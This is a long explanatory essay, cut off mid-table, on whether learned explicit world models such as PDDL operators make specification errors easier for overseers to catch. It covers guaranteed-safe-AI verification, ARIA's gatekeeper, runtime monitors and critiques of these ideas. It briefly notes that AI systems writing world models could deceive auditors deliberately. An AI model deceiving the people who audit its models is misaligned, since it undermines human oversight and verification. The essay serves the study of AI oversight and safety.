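# Do learned explicit world models make specification errors easier to catch?

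## What an explicit action model is and how it can be wrong

In automated planning, an agent such as a household robot or a freight-routing program chooses a sequence of actions before carrying any of them out. It therefore needs to predict what each action will do. One way is to use an action model, a written description of when each action can be taken and what it changes. A program called a planner uses the model to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Engineers used to write action models by hand. Agents can now learn them from experience, or language models can draft them, but the result is still text that a person can read and edit.

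Other agents predict the world with a neural network, whose millions of internal numbers have no stated meaning. Written models are called explicit, and neural ones opaque. Both can be wrong about the world, and an agent with an accurate model can still pursue the wrong goal. Proponents of explicit models hope that an overseer (a person who checks the agent's model and goal, or a tool acting for that person) will find such mistakes by examining the text, before the agent does any damage. Whether this works is mostly an empirical question, but testing it requires being precise about what an explicit model contains and what counts as a mistake in one.

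### States, operators and plans

The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In *PDDL*, a manual written for a planning competition, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) describe the language as a way to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which predicates there are, which actions are possible and what the actions do. A predicate is a named property or relation, such as `(on ?x ?t)`, where the question marks indicate variables. Replacing the variables with objects gives a fact, such as `(on plate kitchen-table)`. A state is a set of facts.

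Take a household robot with one gripper. The entry in its action model for one kind of action is an operator, and its operator for picking an item up from a table might look like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters   (?x - item ?t - table)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?t) (on ?x ?t)
                     (clear ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect       (and (holding ?x)
                     (not (on ?x ?t))
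                     (not (hand-empty))))
```

The parameters are the things involved, here an item and a table. The preconditions must hold before the robot can act. Here, the robot must be at the table, the item must be on that table with nothing on top of it (`clear`), and the gripper must be empty. The effects are the facts the action makes true or false. Afterwards, the robot is holding the item, the item is off the table, and the gripper is no longer empty.

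Applying an operator is set arithmetic. Write *pre* for the facts that an action requires, *add* for those it makes true and *del* for those it makes false. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, give the usual rule. The action is applicable in state *s* if every fact in *pre* belongs to *s*, and the next state is

*s′* = (*s* \ *del*) ∪ *add*

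which is *s* minus the deleted facts plus the added ones. (Their version also allows negative preconditions, facts that must be absent from *s*.) The rule is old. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, already gave every operator a precondition, a delete list and an add list, and their planner used them to work out that a robot should go through a door into the next room and push a box back through it.

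Suppose now that a plate is on the kitchen table, a glass stands on the plate, and the robot waits at the table with its gripper empty. The state is

{`robot-at kitchen-table`, `on plate kitchen-table`, `stacked glass plate`, `clear glass`, `hand-empty`}

The fact `(clear plate)` is missing from this set, and planners treat missing facts as false, so the robot cannot apply `pick-up` to the plate yet. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) calls this treatment of missing facts by its usual name, the closed-world assumption. The robot has three more operators: `unstack`, which lifts one item off another, `put-down`, and `go`, which drives from one table to the other. A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end, such as `(on plate side-table)`. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is applicable in the state left by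 the previous one, and the final state contains the goal. The shortest plan here has five steps: unstack the glass, put it down on the kitchen table, pick up the plate, go to the side table, and put the plate down. At the third step, the planner deletes `(on plate kitchen-table)` and `(hand-empty)`, adds `(holding plate)`, and leaves the other facts unchanged.

A code world model is an explicit model written as a program, often in Python, instead of in PDDL. It computes the next state from a state and an action. For example, `pick-up` would become a function with an if-test for the preconditions and assignments for the effects. In either notation, the action model and the goal together form the specification, which is everything written down for the agent to plan from. A specification error is a mismatch between the action model and the world, or between the goal and what people want.

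Explicit models that nobody writes by hand come from four sources. A learning program can infer operators from traces, which are recorded sequences of actions with all or some of the states between them. It can also query an agent about what would happen if the agent tried a certain plan in a certain state, and build the operators from the answers. A language model can turn text into operators. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), for example, GPT-4 wrote PDDL from short descriptions of a robot's skills. Finally, program synthesis, now usually done with a language model, produces code meant to reproduce the environment's behavior.

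### How a planner reads an omission

The facts that carried over in the third step did so by convention. Nothing in `pick-up` mentions the glass. The PDDL manual states the convention that a predicate's truth stays unchanged if an action's effects do not mention it.

The convention addresses a problem that early researchers ran into. Cordell Green's problem solver derived plans as logical proofs, and it needed a separate axiom for every relation that an action leaves unchanged, such as one saying that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, *M* actions and *N* properties require almost *M* × *N* of these axioms. A robot with 20 actions and 50 predicates would need close to a thousand sentences like "driving to the side table does not change the colour of the plate". The frame problem is how to avoid writing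 them. In *STRIPS*, a note on the planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) named only the relations that an operator affects and simply assumed that all the others remain valid.

This keeps action models short enough to read, but it also gives every omission a meaning. If an operator has no line about the plate's temperature, the model implies that picking up the plate leaves its temperature unchanged. The planner relies on that implication whether the author forgot the effect or considered it and ruled it out. Similarly, an operator with no preconditions is executable in every state, according to the manual, so leaving out a condition implies that it makes no difference. A final state only has to contain the goal facts, so a goal that doesn't mention the glass can be met whatever happens to the glass. An overseer can check the existing lines by ordinary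 proofreading, but has to work out unprompted which lines are missing.

Some of the effects an action model should include are indirect. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, and a spoon resting in the cup moves too. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, treat such indirect effects as a separate problem, the ramification problem, and point out that the original STRIPS language cannot express general laws like "what is in a container goes where the container goes". PDDL partly addresses this with conditional effects. Its manual has an operator for moving a briefcase with a clause that moves everything inside as well, but somebody still has to think of including that clause.

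The default of no change also depends on a sensible choice of predicates. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by inventing the predicate "fridgeon", which applies to every particle in the universe whenever his refrigerator is on. Switching the refrigerator on or off then changes an astronomical number of facts. A person designing a household robot's model would leave this predicate out, but a learning program that invents its own predicates has no basis for excluding it unless its designers supply one.

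Preconditions have a worse problem, which no convention removes. McCarthy's *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires that the oars and rowlocks be present, unbroken and of matching size. Requirements can be added until the rule is almost unusable, and anyone can still think of another. This is called the qualification problem, and `pick-up` has it too: the plate must not be glued to the table, the gripper must have power, and the plate must not be too hot for the gripper's rubber pads. McCarthy proposed letting the reasoner assume that nothing prevents an action unless the known facts imply that something does, but he acknowledged that outside of puzzles the result is a conjecture. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues doubt that the problem belongs to action languages at all. They think it reflects the gap between any physical situation and any representation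 of it, since a representation necessarily abstracts.

Strictly speaking, every explicit model is therefore missing some preconditions, and errors have to be counted against some standard. Researchers generally use one of two. In the first, experts correct the model and someone counts the corrections, as Guan and colleagues did. In the second, the experimenters damage a reference model on purpose and treat the original as the truth, as in the benchmark that Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher use. Neither standard accounts for whatever the experts overlooked or the reference model leaves out.

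An author who suspects a gap in an action model can record the suspicion. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) lets the author attach possible preconditions and effects to an action, each with a weight between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be real. Each entry is either real or not, so ten entries give 1,024 candidate models, and the planner can look for a plan that works in as many of them as possible. This helps with gaps the author suspects, but a precondition the author never thought of gets no weight.

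### Five errors in one operator

If we delete `(clear ?x)` from the preconditions of `pick-up`, the planner returns a three-step plan for getting the plate to the side table: pick up the plate, go, put it down. The plan is valid in the damaged model, and because it is shorter than the correct five-step plan, a planner that looks for the shortest plan will always return it. In the real kitchen, the glass on the plate falls over as soon as the plate tilts. The model predicts that the glass arrives safely on top of the plate, because no effect deleted `(stacked glass plate)` and it still holds in the final state.

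GPT-4 made this mistake. In the household model that Guan and colleagues obtained, the operator for picking up an object required that the object not be stacked on anything else, a condition that the prompt had spelled out. It did not require that nothing be stacked on the object, even though the model already had predicates that could express this. Having a suitable predicate matters because, in the simple form of PDDL that Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher work with, a precondition can mention only an operator's own parameters. `(stacked ?y ?x)` involves a second item `?y`, for which `pick-up` has no parameter, so the condition can't be written without the one-place predicate `clear`. Fuller versions of PDDL can express "there is no `?y` such that", but this makes the operator longer.

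An unnecessary precondition has the opposite effect. Suppose a learning program has only seen the robot pick up clean dishes, and so includes `(clean ?x)` in the preconditions for picking something up. Under this model, the robot can never pick up a dirty plate. If the plate can only be washed at the sink, the planner reports that no plan exists. If there is also a cloth within reach, the planner may have the robot wipe the plate just to satisfy the precondition, then carry it to the sink for washing. GPT-4 also made this kind of error. Its operator for slicing food required the food to be on a cutting board and directly on the furniture at the same time, so the robot could never slice anything.

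Errors of this type rarely break anything, and a missing plan draws attention, but it doesn't show where the fault lies. *ViPlan* (2025), a benchmark in which vision-language models judge from images which predicates hold, reports similar symptoms from perception errors. If the vision model wrongly judges a precondition unmet, a valid and necessary action stays blocked and the episode reaches a dead end. If it wrongly judges a precondition met, the robot attempts an action that cannot succeed, sometimes repeatedly. An overseer who sees a blocked action has to work out whether the operator's preconditions are too strict or the vision model has misjudged the scene.

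A model can also be missing an effect, as when the original operator lacks only `(not (hand-empty))`. If the glass and the plate start side by side on the kitchen table and the goal is to have both on the side table, the correct plan takes seven steps, because a robot with one gripper has to make two trips. Without the effect, the gripper still counts as empty while it holds the glass, so the planner finds a five-step plan: pick up the glass, pick up the plate, go to the side table, put down one, put down the other. When the robot runs this plan, the second step fails or the robot crushes the glass against the plate.

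Omissions can also spread across several operators that each look reasonable. GPT-4's operator for stacking one object on another recorded that the first object was stacked, but not what it was stacked on. Its operator for unstacking therefore did not check that the first object was on the second, yet it marked the second as clear. If a book is on a box and a mug is on a plate, the model lets the robot "unstack" the book from the plate, and then lists the plate as clear with the mug still on it. The expert annotators noticed the gap, but someone who read only one of the operators might miss it because the predicate names look sensible.

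Effects can also be superfluous or contradictory. For mashing food in a blender, GPT-4 listed both that the food is in the receptacle and that it is not. The update rule deletes facts before adding them, so a planner that follows it exactly would record the food as being in the blender and continue without raising an error.

The robot's vocabulary has no way to express that an item is broken. This does no harm as long as the robot only lifts items and sets them down. Suppose it also has an operator, `tip`, which knocks an item off whatever it stands on and onto the floor. The task with the glass on the plate now has a four-step solution, one step shorter than the careful plan: tip the glass off, pick up the plate, go, put it down. The model correctly places the glass on the floor afterward, but it has no fact that could distinguish a broken glass from an intact one. The packing robot in *Domain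 Concretization from Examples* (2020) is a published example of such a gap. It has operators for opening boxes and for grasping, placing and stacking items, but its model lacks the predicate `not_fragile`, so the planner cannot tell which items should not go under others.

A missing predicate is harder to fix than a missing precondition or effect. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher define an atomic repair as adding or removing one precondition or effect, built from a predicate already in the model, so no number of these repairs can introduce `broken`. Someone has to add the predicate, check every operator to decide which ones can break things, and give the robot a way to perceive whether something is broken.

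Suppose somebody does all that, and `tip` now has the effect `(broken ?x)`. The action model is now right about the glass, but the planner still returns the four-step plan because the goal, `(on plate side-table)`, doesn't require the glass to stay intact. The breakage is a side effect, which is a change that a plan causes but its goal doesn't specify. Adding `(not (broken glass))` to the goal makes the planner return the careful five-step plan again, but the added condition covers only this glass.

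PDDL's introductory example illustrates the same problem. A dictionary and a briefcase are at home, with a paycheck inside the briefcase, and the owner wants the dictionary and the briefcase at work. Putting the dictionary in the briefcase and moving the briefcase would achieve this, but would also take the paycheck to work. The example's goal therefore has a third clause, that the paycheck be at home, which forces the planner to take the paycheck out first, but the owner had to remember to include it. In the household experiments of Guan and colleagues, the planner occasionally put a knife down on a toaster even with corrected operators, because no precondition or goal ruled it out.

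### The same mistakes without a line

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict an environment's next state as text, and sorts them by where the prediction takes place. In the first family, a language model makes the prediction in its own forward pass, the calculations that turn an input into an output. In the second, the language model writes code, in PDDL or Python for instance, and the world model is that code together with the program that executes it. The first family is opaque even when its predictions are in plain English, because a reader can see the predicted state but not the rule that led to it.

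An opaque model can make all the same mistakes in the kitchen. Given a glass on a plate and the action "pick up the plate", it may predict that the plate ends up in the gripper with the glass still standing on it, just as the explicit model does without `(clear ?x)`. But the opaque model has no list of preconditions that an overseer could check for a missing `clear`. The overseer can test its predictions against what really happens, but one bad prediction about a glass on a plate is weak evidence about a mug on a book, because the network may treat the two differently. In PDDL, the missing precondition affects every item on every table, and restoring that one line fixes the error for all of them.

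A network that generates the whole next state has no built-in rule that unmentioned things stay the same, so it can change the plate's colour for no reason. Some designers have the network predict only the changes, though Li and colleagues present this mainly as a way to handle very large states such as web pages. But a network trained on enough kitchen footage might predict shards on the floor even if nobody had thought to name a predicate `broken`.

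### What "easier to catch" means

Whether explicit models make errors easier to catch depends on four quantities, which can move in different directions.

An overseer should find more of the real errors and raise fewer false alarms. The usual measures are recall, the share of real errors that the overseer reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are right. If a model contains ten errors and the overseer reports eight, of which six are real, recall is 0.6 and precision is 0.75. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is about 0.67. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher score proposed repairs this way. They also warn that a repair set can have a high F1 score and still leave a model that fails some of its tests, and this applies to any overseer.

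Third, Guan and colleagues argue that correcting an action model takes a person no more effort than correcting plans, because anyone who checks a plan already has to keep the actions' preconditions and effects in mind. They also argue that a corrected operator stays corrected, while an agent that plans without a model can repeat a mistake in every new plan. How much effort this saves depends on how often people reuse the model. If a robot performs one task once, a three-step plan takes less time to read than a model with twenty-two operators.

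The fourth is timing, since finding an error after the glass has fallen is too late to count as catching it. The five errors tend to appear at different stages. A superfluous precondition often shows up during planning, because the planner finds no plan. A missing precondition or effect tends to produce a plan that looks fine, and Guan and colleagues expect users to overlook some of these errors when they read the model and to notice them only in a finished plan or a failed execution. With a missing predicate or an incomplete goal, the goal test can pass even after a bad execution. The plate is on the side table, and nobody finds the error until a person walks into the kitchen and sees the glass.

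## Three views on what explicit models offer an overseer

Researchers disagree about whether an overseer with access to the action model would have found the fault before the glass broke. Some hold the inspection view, that careful reading would expose most errors with less effort than the alternatives. Others hold the false-assurance view, that reading would reassure people about models that are wrong. A third group holds the testing view, that software should run and query the model, and people should judge only the odd cases it finds. Few people hold any of these views in pure form, and several researchers have offered arguments for two of them.

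### Correcting the model at its source

Guan and colleagues arrive at the inspection view from a weakness in the alternative they reject, a language model that writes plans directly. Such a planner, they point out, gets feedback only after the agent has started acting. With an action model, people can make their corrections before the agent moves. Hunt (2024), in *Utilization and Synthesis of Symbolic World Models*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, likewise counts ease of verification among the advantages of symbolic models over neural ones. The full argument has five premises:

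1. Every part of an explicit model has a stated meaning. `(hand-empty)` stands for a condition that a person can check by looking at the gripper, and nobody can do that with a single number inside a neural network.
2. A planner has no information about actions except what the model contains. If a plan fails although the initial state and the goal were right, the fault lies in some operator, or in the vocabulary that the operators share.
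3. Correcting an operator corrects every later plan that uses it.
4. Checking operators is no harder than checking plans.
5. People can do all this before the agent acts.

An overseer with an explicit model can therefore find errors earlier and with less work than one who has to judge plans or behavior case by case.

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, since a planner applies the same operator every time. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which only compares people's ability to check operators with their ability to check plans. It could be true even if people were bad at both.

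Guan and colleagues do not expect most overseers to read PDDL. In their system, GPT-4 has to write an English description of every predicate it invents, and it uses these descriptions to translate the operators for the user. If the user points out that the robot can no longer pick food up after mashing it, GPT-4 adds the missing effect to the operator. A syntax checker handles malformed PDDL, so people only have to catch the factual errors. Far more people can inspect the model this way, but they judge an English translation that can differ from the PDDL the planner uses.

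*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for inspecting a model of the world rather than the agent that acts in it. It notes that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. By analogy, an interpretable world model may be much easier to build than an interpretable agent that performs well. The paper adds that whether this holds in a given domain is an empirical question.

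### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is also the most ambitious proposal for using inspectable models. The paper, whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, calls for developers of powerful AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees comparable to what society expects for aircraft and nuclear plants. It argues that testing alone can't provide them because testers may miss a serious failure. The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, showing that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

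In the paper's household robot example, the world model would cover the layouts of homes and the constraints on the robot, and the safety specification would require that no person come to harm. In the kitchen example, the world model corresponds to the action model, and the safety specification to the part of the goal that rules out damage. The definition also requires the world model to cover every potential future effect that matters to the safety specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution about those effects. A world model that omits such an effect therefore doesn't meet the definition.

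*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) was a forerunner of the proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people could let an AI system they distrust search for the proof and rely only on the checker, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and checking a proof takes little computation. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make sure that it includes every desirable property.

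Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, just above having no world model. At level 2, a machine-learned system generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires models formally verified as sound abstractions of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because its safety specifications must hold in every possible world. A program written by a language model could belong to level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. Writing the model as code makes the audit possible, but unaudited code would still rank low.

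The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, set out to build a system of this kind. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, describes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. AI systems would propose changes to the safety specification and to a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and people would review every change, much as programmers review each other's code. Another AI system would search for a proof that the agent meets the specification, and a simple, trusted program would check it.

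One of Dalrymple's sample specifications limits the harm that an AI controller may cause. Simplified, it is

P(someone comes to harm under the AI controller *and* would not have done so had it done nothing) < 1/10,000

For each way the unknowns might turn out, the verifier runs the world model twice, once with the controller and once with a controller that does nothing. It then bounds the probability of the cases in which someone is harmed only in the first run. If we replace the person with a glass and use the `pick-up` operator without `(clear ?x)` as the world model, the model predicts in both runs that the glass stays upright on its plate. The proof therefore succeeds, but the glass falls when the robot lifts the plate.

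Dalrymple is aware of this dependence. In the thesis, Dalrymple calls the mathematical models the "root of trust" for the whole certification and says that teams of humans must audit them, so the modelling language has to be understandable to people as well as suited to proofs. Dalrymple also wanted the language to let experts and AI assistants introduce whatever concepts an application needs, instead of having programmers fix a list of the kinds of things in the world beforehand. The auditors would therefore also have to judge whether the vocabulary was adequate.

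### Can anyone validate the world model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbol systems, not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software of the Perseverance rover's lander, which landed successfully on Mars, but the tool showed only that the software would run as designed. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions, so a perfect proof about the software would not reduce the other 80%.

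Dickson also doubts that anyone can build good enough models of the most serious threats. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person, a model would have to simulate all of the body's some 36 trillion cells over years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Even with a good model, someone would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions and would have to confirm that the actual machine matches the one described in the proof.

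Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, sums up the objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, and would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) makes a related argument about world models written by language models. Planners compute safety measures, such as whether an agent can undo its actions, from the model, not from the actual situation. If the model omits a person whom a decision affects, the measure changes, and even a correct planner cannot compensate.

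Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model and that every model is imperfect, but argues that a useful model needs to be sound rather than exact. Everything a sound model implies is true, even if it leaves a lot open. For example, a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 can be right without predicting the exact temperature. For the virus, Ammann suggests comparing each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone, and showing this doesn't require simulating a human body. This conservative test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

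A `pick-up` operator could be written cautiously, so that anything on top of a lifted plate may end up anywhere. A planner that had to guarantee the glass's position would then unstack the glass first. This is better than an operator that predicts the wrong outcome with certainty. But somebody still has to realize that lifting a plate endangers whatever stands on it, and designers can be cautious only about facts that the model can express. A model with no `broken` predicate can't represent breakage, however cautiously its designers treat positions.

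Dalrymple and colleagues also want the guarantee to reflect uncertainty about the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a plan is safe for *n* steps according to the model. The plan is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001, that is about 99.5% for a five-step plan, 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The arithmetic is sound, but the critics can object that the proof does not supply ε, so someone has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world.

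That comparison can continue after deployment. Ammann recommends a monitor that checks incoming observations against the model's predictions and switches to a simpler, safer controller when they diverge. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if anybody believed they had a guarantee. This seems too harsh, since a guarantee that depends on a model is a good reason to check that the model still fits. The bigger difficulty is that the monitor may detect a divergence too late to prevent harm, such as after the glass has already fallen.

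Part of the dispute is about scope. Ammann recommends the approach for domains that science understands well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and considers it unsuited to chatbots or to problems that depend on what individual people do. The paper's own example of a household robot is hard to reconcile with this limit, unless the designers allow for everything a resident might do, as the paper suggests for human behavior in general. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, and the dangers of general AI to argue that they are necessary. But some of the proposals are narrower than the critics assumed. Omohundro replied that a DNA synthesis machine would only have to refuse any sequence missing from a list that a safety board had approved, without working out which sequences are safe.

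Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be so, but the accurate model could be inside a neural network, and its existence wouldn't show that anyone can write a version people can read. They also argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Here they concede that the model may be mistaken and claim only that the mistake will be written down where somebody can challenge it, which helps an overseer only if somebody notices it.

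### Readable and wrong

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, doubt that people notice specification errors. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on how quantities change over time. One formula they reproduce from earlier work imposes one condition if a quantity *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, and a different condition if it does not. Each symbol has a definition, and the formula fits on two lines. They observe that researchers in formal logic tend to call a specification interpretable when its numbers have meanings like this and it isn't too long, but hardly ever say how long is too long, or for whom.

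They looked for evidence behind such claims in papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022. Of 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable, 22 cited no social science showing that their methods suited human readers, and none had anyone other than the authors try to interpret the specifications. Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 people. Their argument, combined with the problem of omissions, goes further than a complaint about missing evidence:

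1. Someone who reads a specification for safety has to consider everything it permits. People tend to look for one plan that works, and stop when they find it.
2. People accept a specification more readily than they reject it, so they are most likely to err when the specification is wrong.
3. An omission has no line to read, so the reader has nothing to disagree with.
4. Names suggest meanings that the logic lacks. A reader who sees `clear` thinks of an empty surface, whereas the planner gets only the conditions and effects in which the symbol appears.
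5. Readers, including experts, can be as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

If all this is true, approval from an overseer who has read the model is weak evidence that the model is right, and anyone who relies on that approval may be worse off than if nobody had read the model.

The `pick-up` operator without the precondition `(clear ?x)` shows how the premises combine. Every remaining line is correct and sounds like picking something up. A reader who imagines lifting a plate with nothing on it will find that the operator works. Names make such errors harder to notice. If someone replaced `clear` with `p17` throughout the model, the planner would return the same plans, but a reader would have to work out what `p17` meant from the operators that use it, and might discover that they are inconsistent.

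This argument has two limits. First, Siu and colleagues studied constraints on whole robot plans, and asked whether every plan that met the constraints would succeed. An overseer who checks one operator has a smaller task, although an action model contains many operators that interact. Second, premises 1 to 4 imply that people find too few errors by reading a model, not that reading it does harm. It would do harm only if people who had read the model took fewer precautions than they otherwise would.

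Siu and colleagues still see some use for formal specifications. They suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that people's readiness to approve does less harm. They also suggest presenting a specification with examples of the behavior it allows, and training people to look for ways to break rules, as auditors do. Showing examples of behavior shifts some of the work from reading the model to running it.

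### Running and questioning the model

ARIA's programme also moved in this direction, but for a different reason. Its 2024 plan included a separate effort to train AI systems to build models and proofs. In a November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said ARIA had cancelled the selection of a team for this work shortly before applications closed. General-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple now thought many of the required abilities would arrive without ARIA's help.

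The following May, Ammann, who had taken over as programme director, published a new thesis. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) reports that ARIA moved £18 million from training AI systems to tools for modelling and verification. The programme also turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, because countries had become less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

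The new thesis addresses what is left for people to do once AI systems write models and proofs in bulk. As verification scales up, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and these are what people need to understand and audit carefully. A proof checker can establish that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true or that the specification describes what people want. The thesis therefore calls for tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and direct their attention to where it is most needed.

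The format of the models also changes. According to Dalrymple's thesis, auditing requires a language that people can understand. Ammann still wants people and AI to work on models together, in text and diagrams, but plans to store the models as structured objects instead of source files, because AI agents will be the heaviest users. Under this plan, people would no longer examine a model mainly by reading its source text.

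The reasoning behind the testing view can be set out as six premises:

1. Software can run an explicit model. It can ask what the model predicts for any state and action, or search for a plan that reaches the goal and still ends badly.
2. Software can examine far more cases than a reader can, and the thousandth costs no more than the first.
3. A counterexample turns an abstract error into a concrete scene, which a person can judge without knowing the notation.
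4. This works for omissions too, since a missing condition changes what the model predicts even though it has no line.
5. AI systems now produce models and proofs faster than people can read them, so people have to choose what to look at.
6. Machines cannot settle what people want, or which risks they accept, so those are the decisions to bring to people.

An explicit model, on this account, helps an overseer mainly by producing good questions.

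In the kitchen, a tool could run the damaged `pick-up` on a plate with a glass on it and show the plate in the gripper with the glass still standing on it. An overseer who had overlooked the missing `(clear ?x)` might well object to this result. The tool would have to choose that case from a huge number of harmless ones, and Ammann suggests choosing cases that are likely to surprise a person. To do that, the tool would need a fair idea of what people expect.

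Premise 1 may also weaken this argument for explicit models, because software can run an opaque model too and show people its strangest predictions. If most of the benefit comes from testing, an overseer with a neural network may get much of it. Explicit models would keep an advantage where a tool can prove something about all states at once, or where correcting one line fixes a whole class of failures. It is hard to tell from the argument alone how large that advantage is in practice.

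The tools may also be wrong. Ammann warns against automating world modelling completely, because that would expose people to the AI systems' mistakes and possibly to deliberate deception. The 2026 thesis likewise lists as an open question how far AI systems will remain reliable and aligned enough for the work. A language model that checks operators may miss the same errors as the one that wrote them. For this reason Ammann wants the rest of the work to be legible enough to review thoroughly, so the testing view still includes some inspection, as a check on the tools.

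### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, beginning with how accurate learned operators are before anyone checks them. Experts can reasonably hope to correct a model by hand if it has a few errors among hundreds of correct lines, but if errors are everywhere, inspecting the model amounts to rewriting it. The kinds of error also matter, since some stop the planner and others go unnoticed.

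The case for inspection depends on predicates meaning what their names suggest, at least most of the time. But a name may not match the condition it labels when a language model chooses the name, or when a neural network decides from a camera image whether `clear` holds. Operators that look correct would then describe something other than what the reader has in mind.

Supporters of inspection expect people who read a model to find most of its errors, whereas Siu and colleagues expect readers to miss errors and approve the model anyway. The testing view depends instead on whether software and language models find the errors that people miss without raising too many false alarms.

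Rules and effects missing from the model are the hardest cases for all three views. A reader has no line to question, and a tool that runs the model can reveal only consequences that the model can express. Wrong goals are a separate difficulty, because a plan can break a glass that the goal did not cover even when the action model is entirely accurate. Catching such an error depends partly on whether seeing the predicted outcome makes people realize what they forgot to ask for.

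The case for explicit models depends on whether they do better than opaque ones under comparable scrutiny. An overseer can also test a neural network, watch it run and partly examine its internal workings. The comparison has to count the accuracy and coverage lost by using an explicit model, as well as the errors it helps people catch.

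## How accurate learned operators are

Operators that a program infers from traces differ sharply from those a language model writes, both in how many errors they contain and in whether those errors are extra or missing lines.

### Learning from successful traces

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider agents whose actions must not fail. Their example is a team of tiny robots that deliver a drug inside a patient's body and could not stop and replan after a mistake. Such an agent cannot learn by trial and error, so it learns only from traces of plans that worked, recorded, for instance, while a person operated the machine.

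A successful action reveals less than one might expect. A fact that was false beforehand cannot be a precondition, but a fact that was true may or may not be one. A fact that changed must be an effect. A fact that was true before and after may also be an effect, one that had nothing left to do. The traces therefore only bound the operator:

∅ ⊆ *preconditions* ⊆ facts that held before every use

facts that changed in some use ⊆ *effects* ⊆ facts that held after every use

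Stern and Juba's learner keeps the longest list of preconditions that the traces allow, and the shortest list of effects.

Their version learned about each concrete action separately, so driving a truck from A to B taught it nothing about driving from B to C. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, extended the method to operators with parameters. Every recorded use of `pick-up`, on whatever item and table, now contributes to the same entry. The algorithm has three steps:

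1. Start with no effects, and with every condition that the operator's parameters and the known predicates can express as a precondition, both as it stands and negated.
2. For each recorded use, delete the preconditions that were false just before it.
3. For each recorded use, add every fact that changed as an effect.

Suppose the kitchen robot's vocabulary also includes `clean`, `dry` and `lamp-on`. Leaving aside `stacked`, which relates two items, `pick-up` could mention eight predicates, so it starts with sixteen candidate preconditions. The learner then gets three recorded uses. The robot picks up a clean, dry plate from the kitchen table with the lamp on, then a clean, dry glass from the side table with the lamp off, and then a clean, wet cup from the kitchen table with the lamp on. The first use eliminates eight of the sixteen candidates. The other eight fare as follows:

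| Candidate precondition | Before plate | Before glass | Before cup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(robot-at ?t)` | true | true | true | kept |
| `(on ?x ?t)` | true | true | true | kept |
| `(clear ?x)` | true | true | true | kept |
| `(hand-empty)` | true | true | true | kept |
| `(not (holding ?x))` | true | true | true | kept |
| `(clean ?x)` | true | true | true | kept |
| `(dry ?x)` | true | true | false | deleted |
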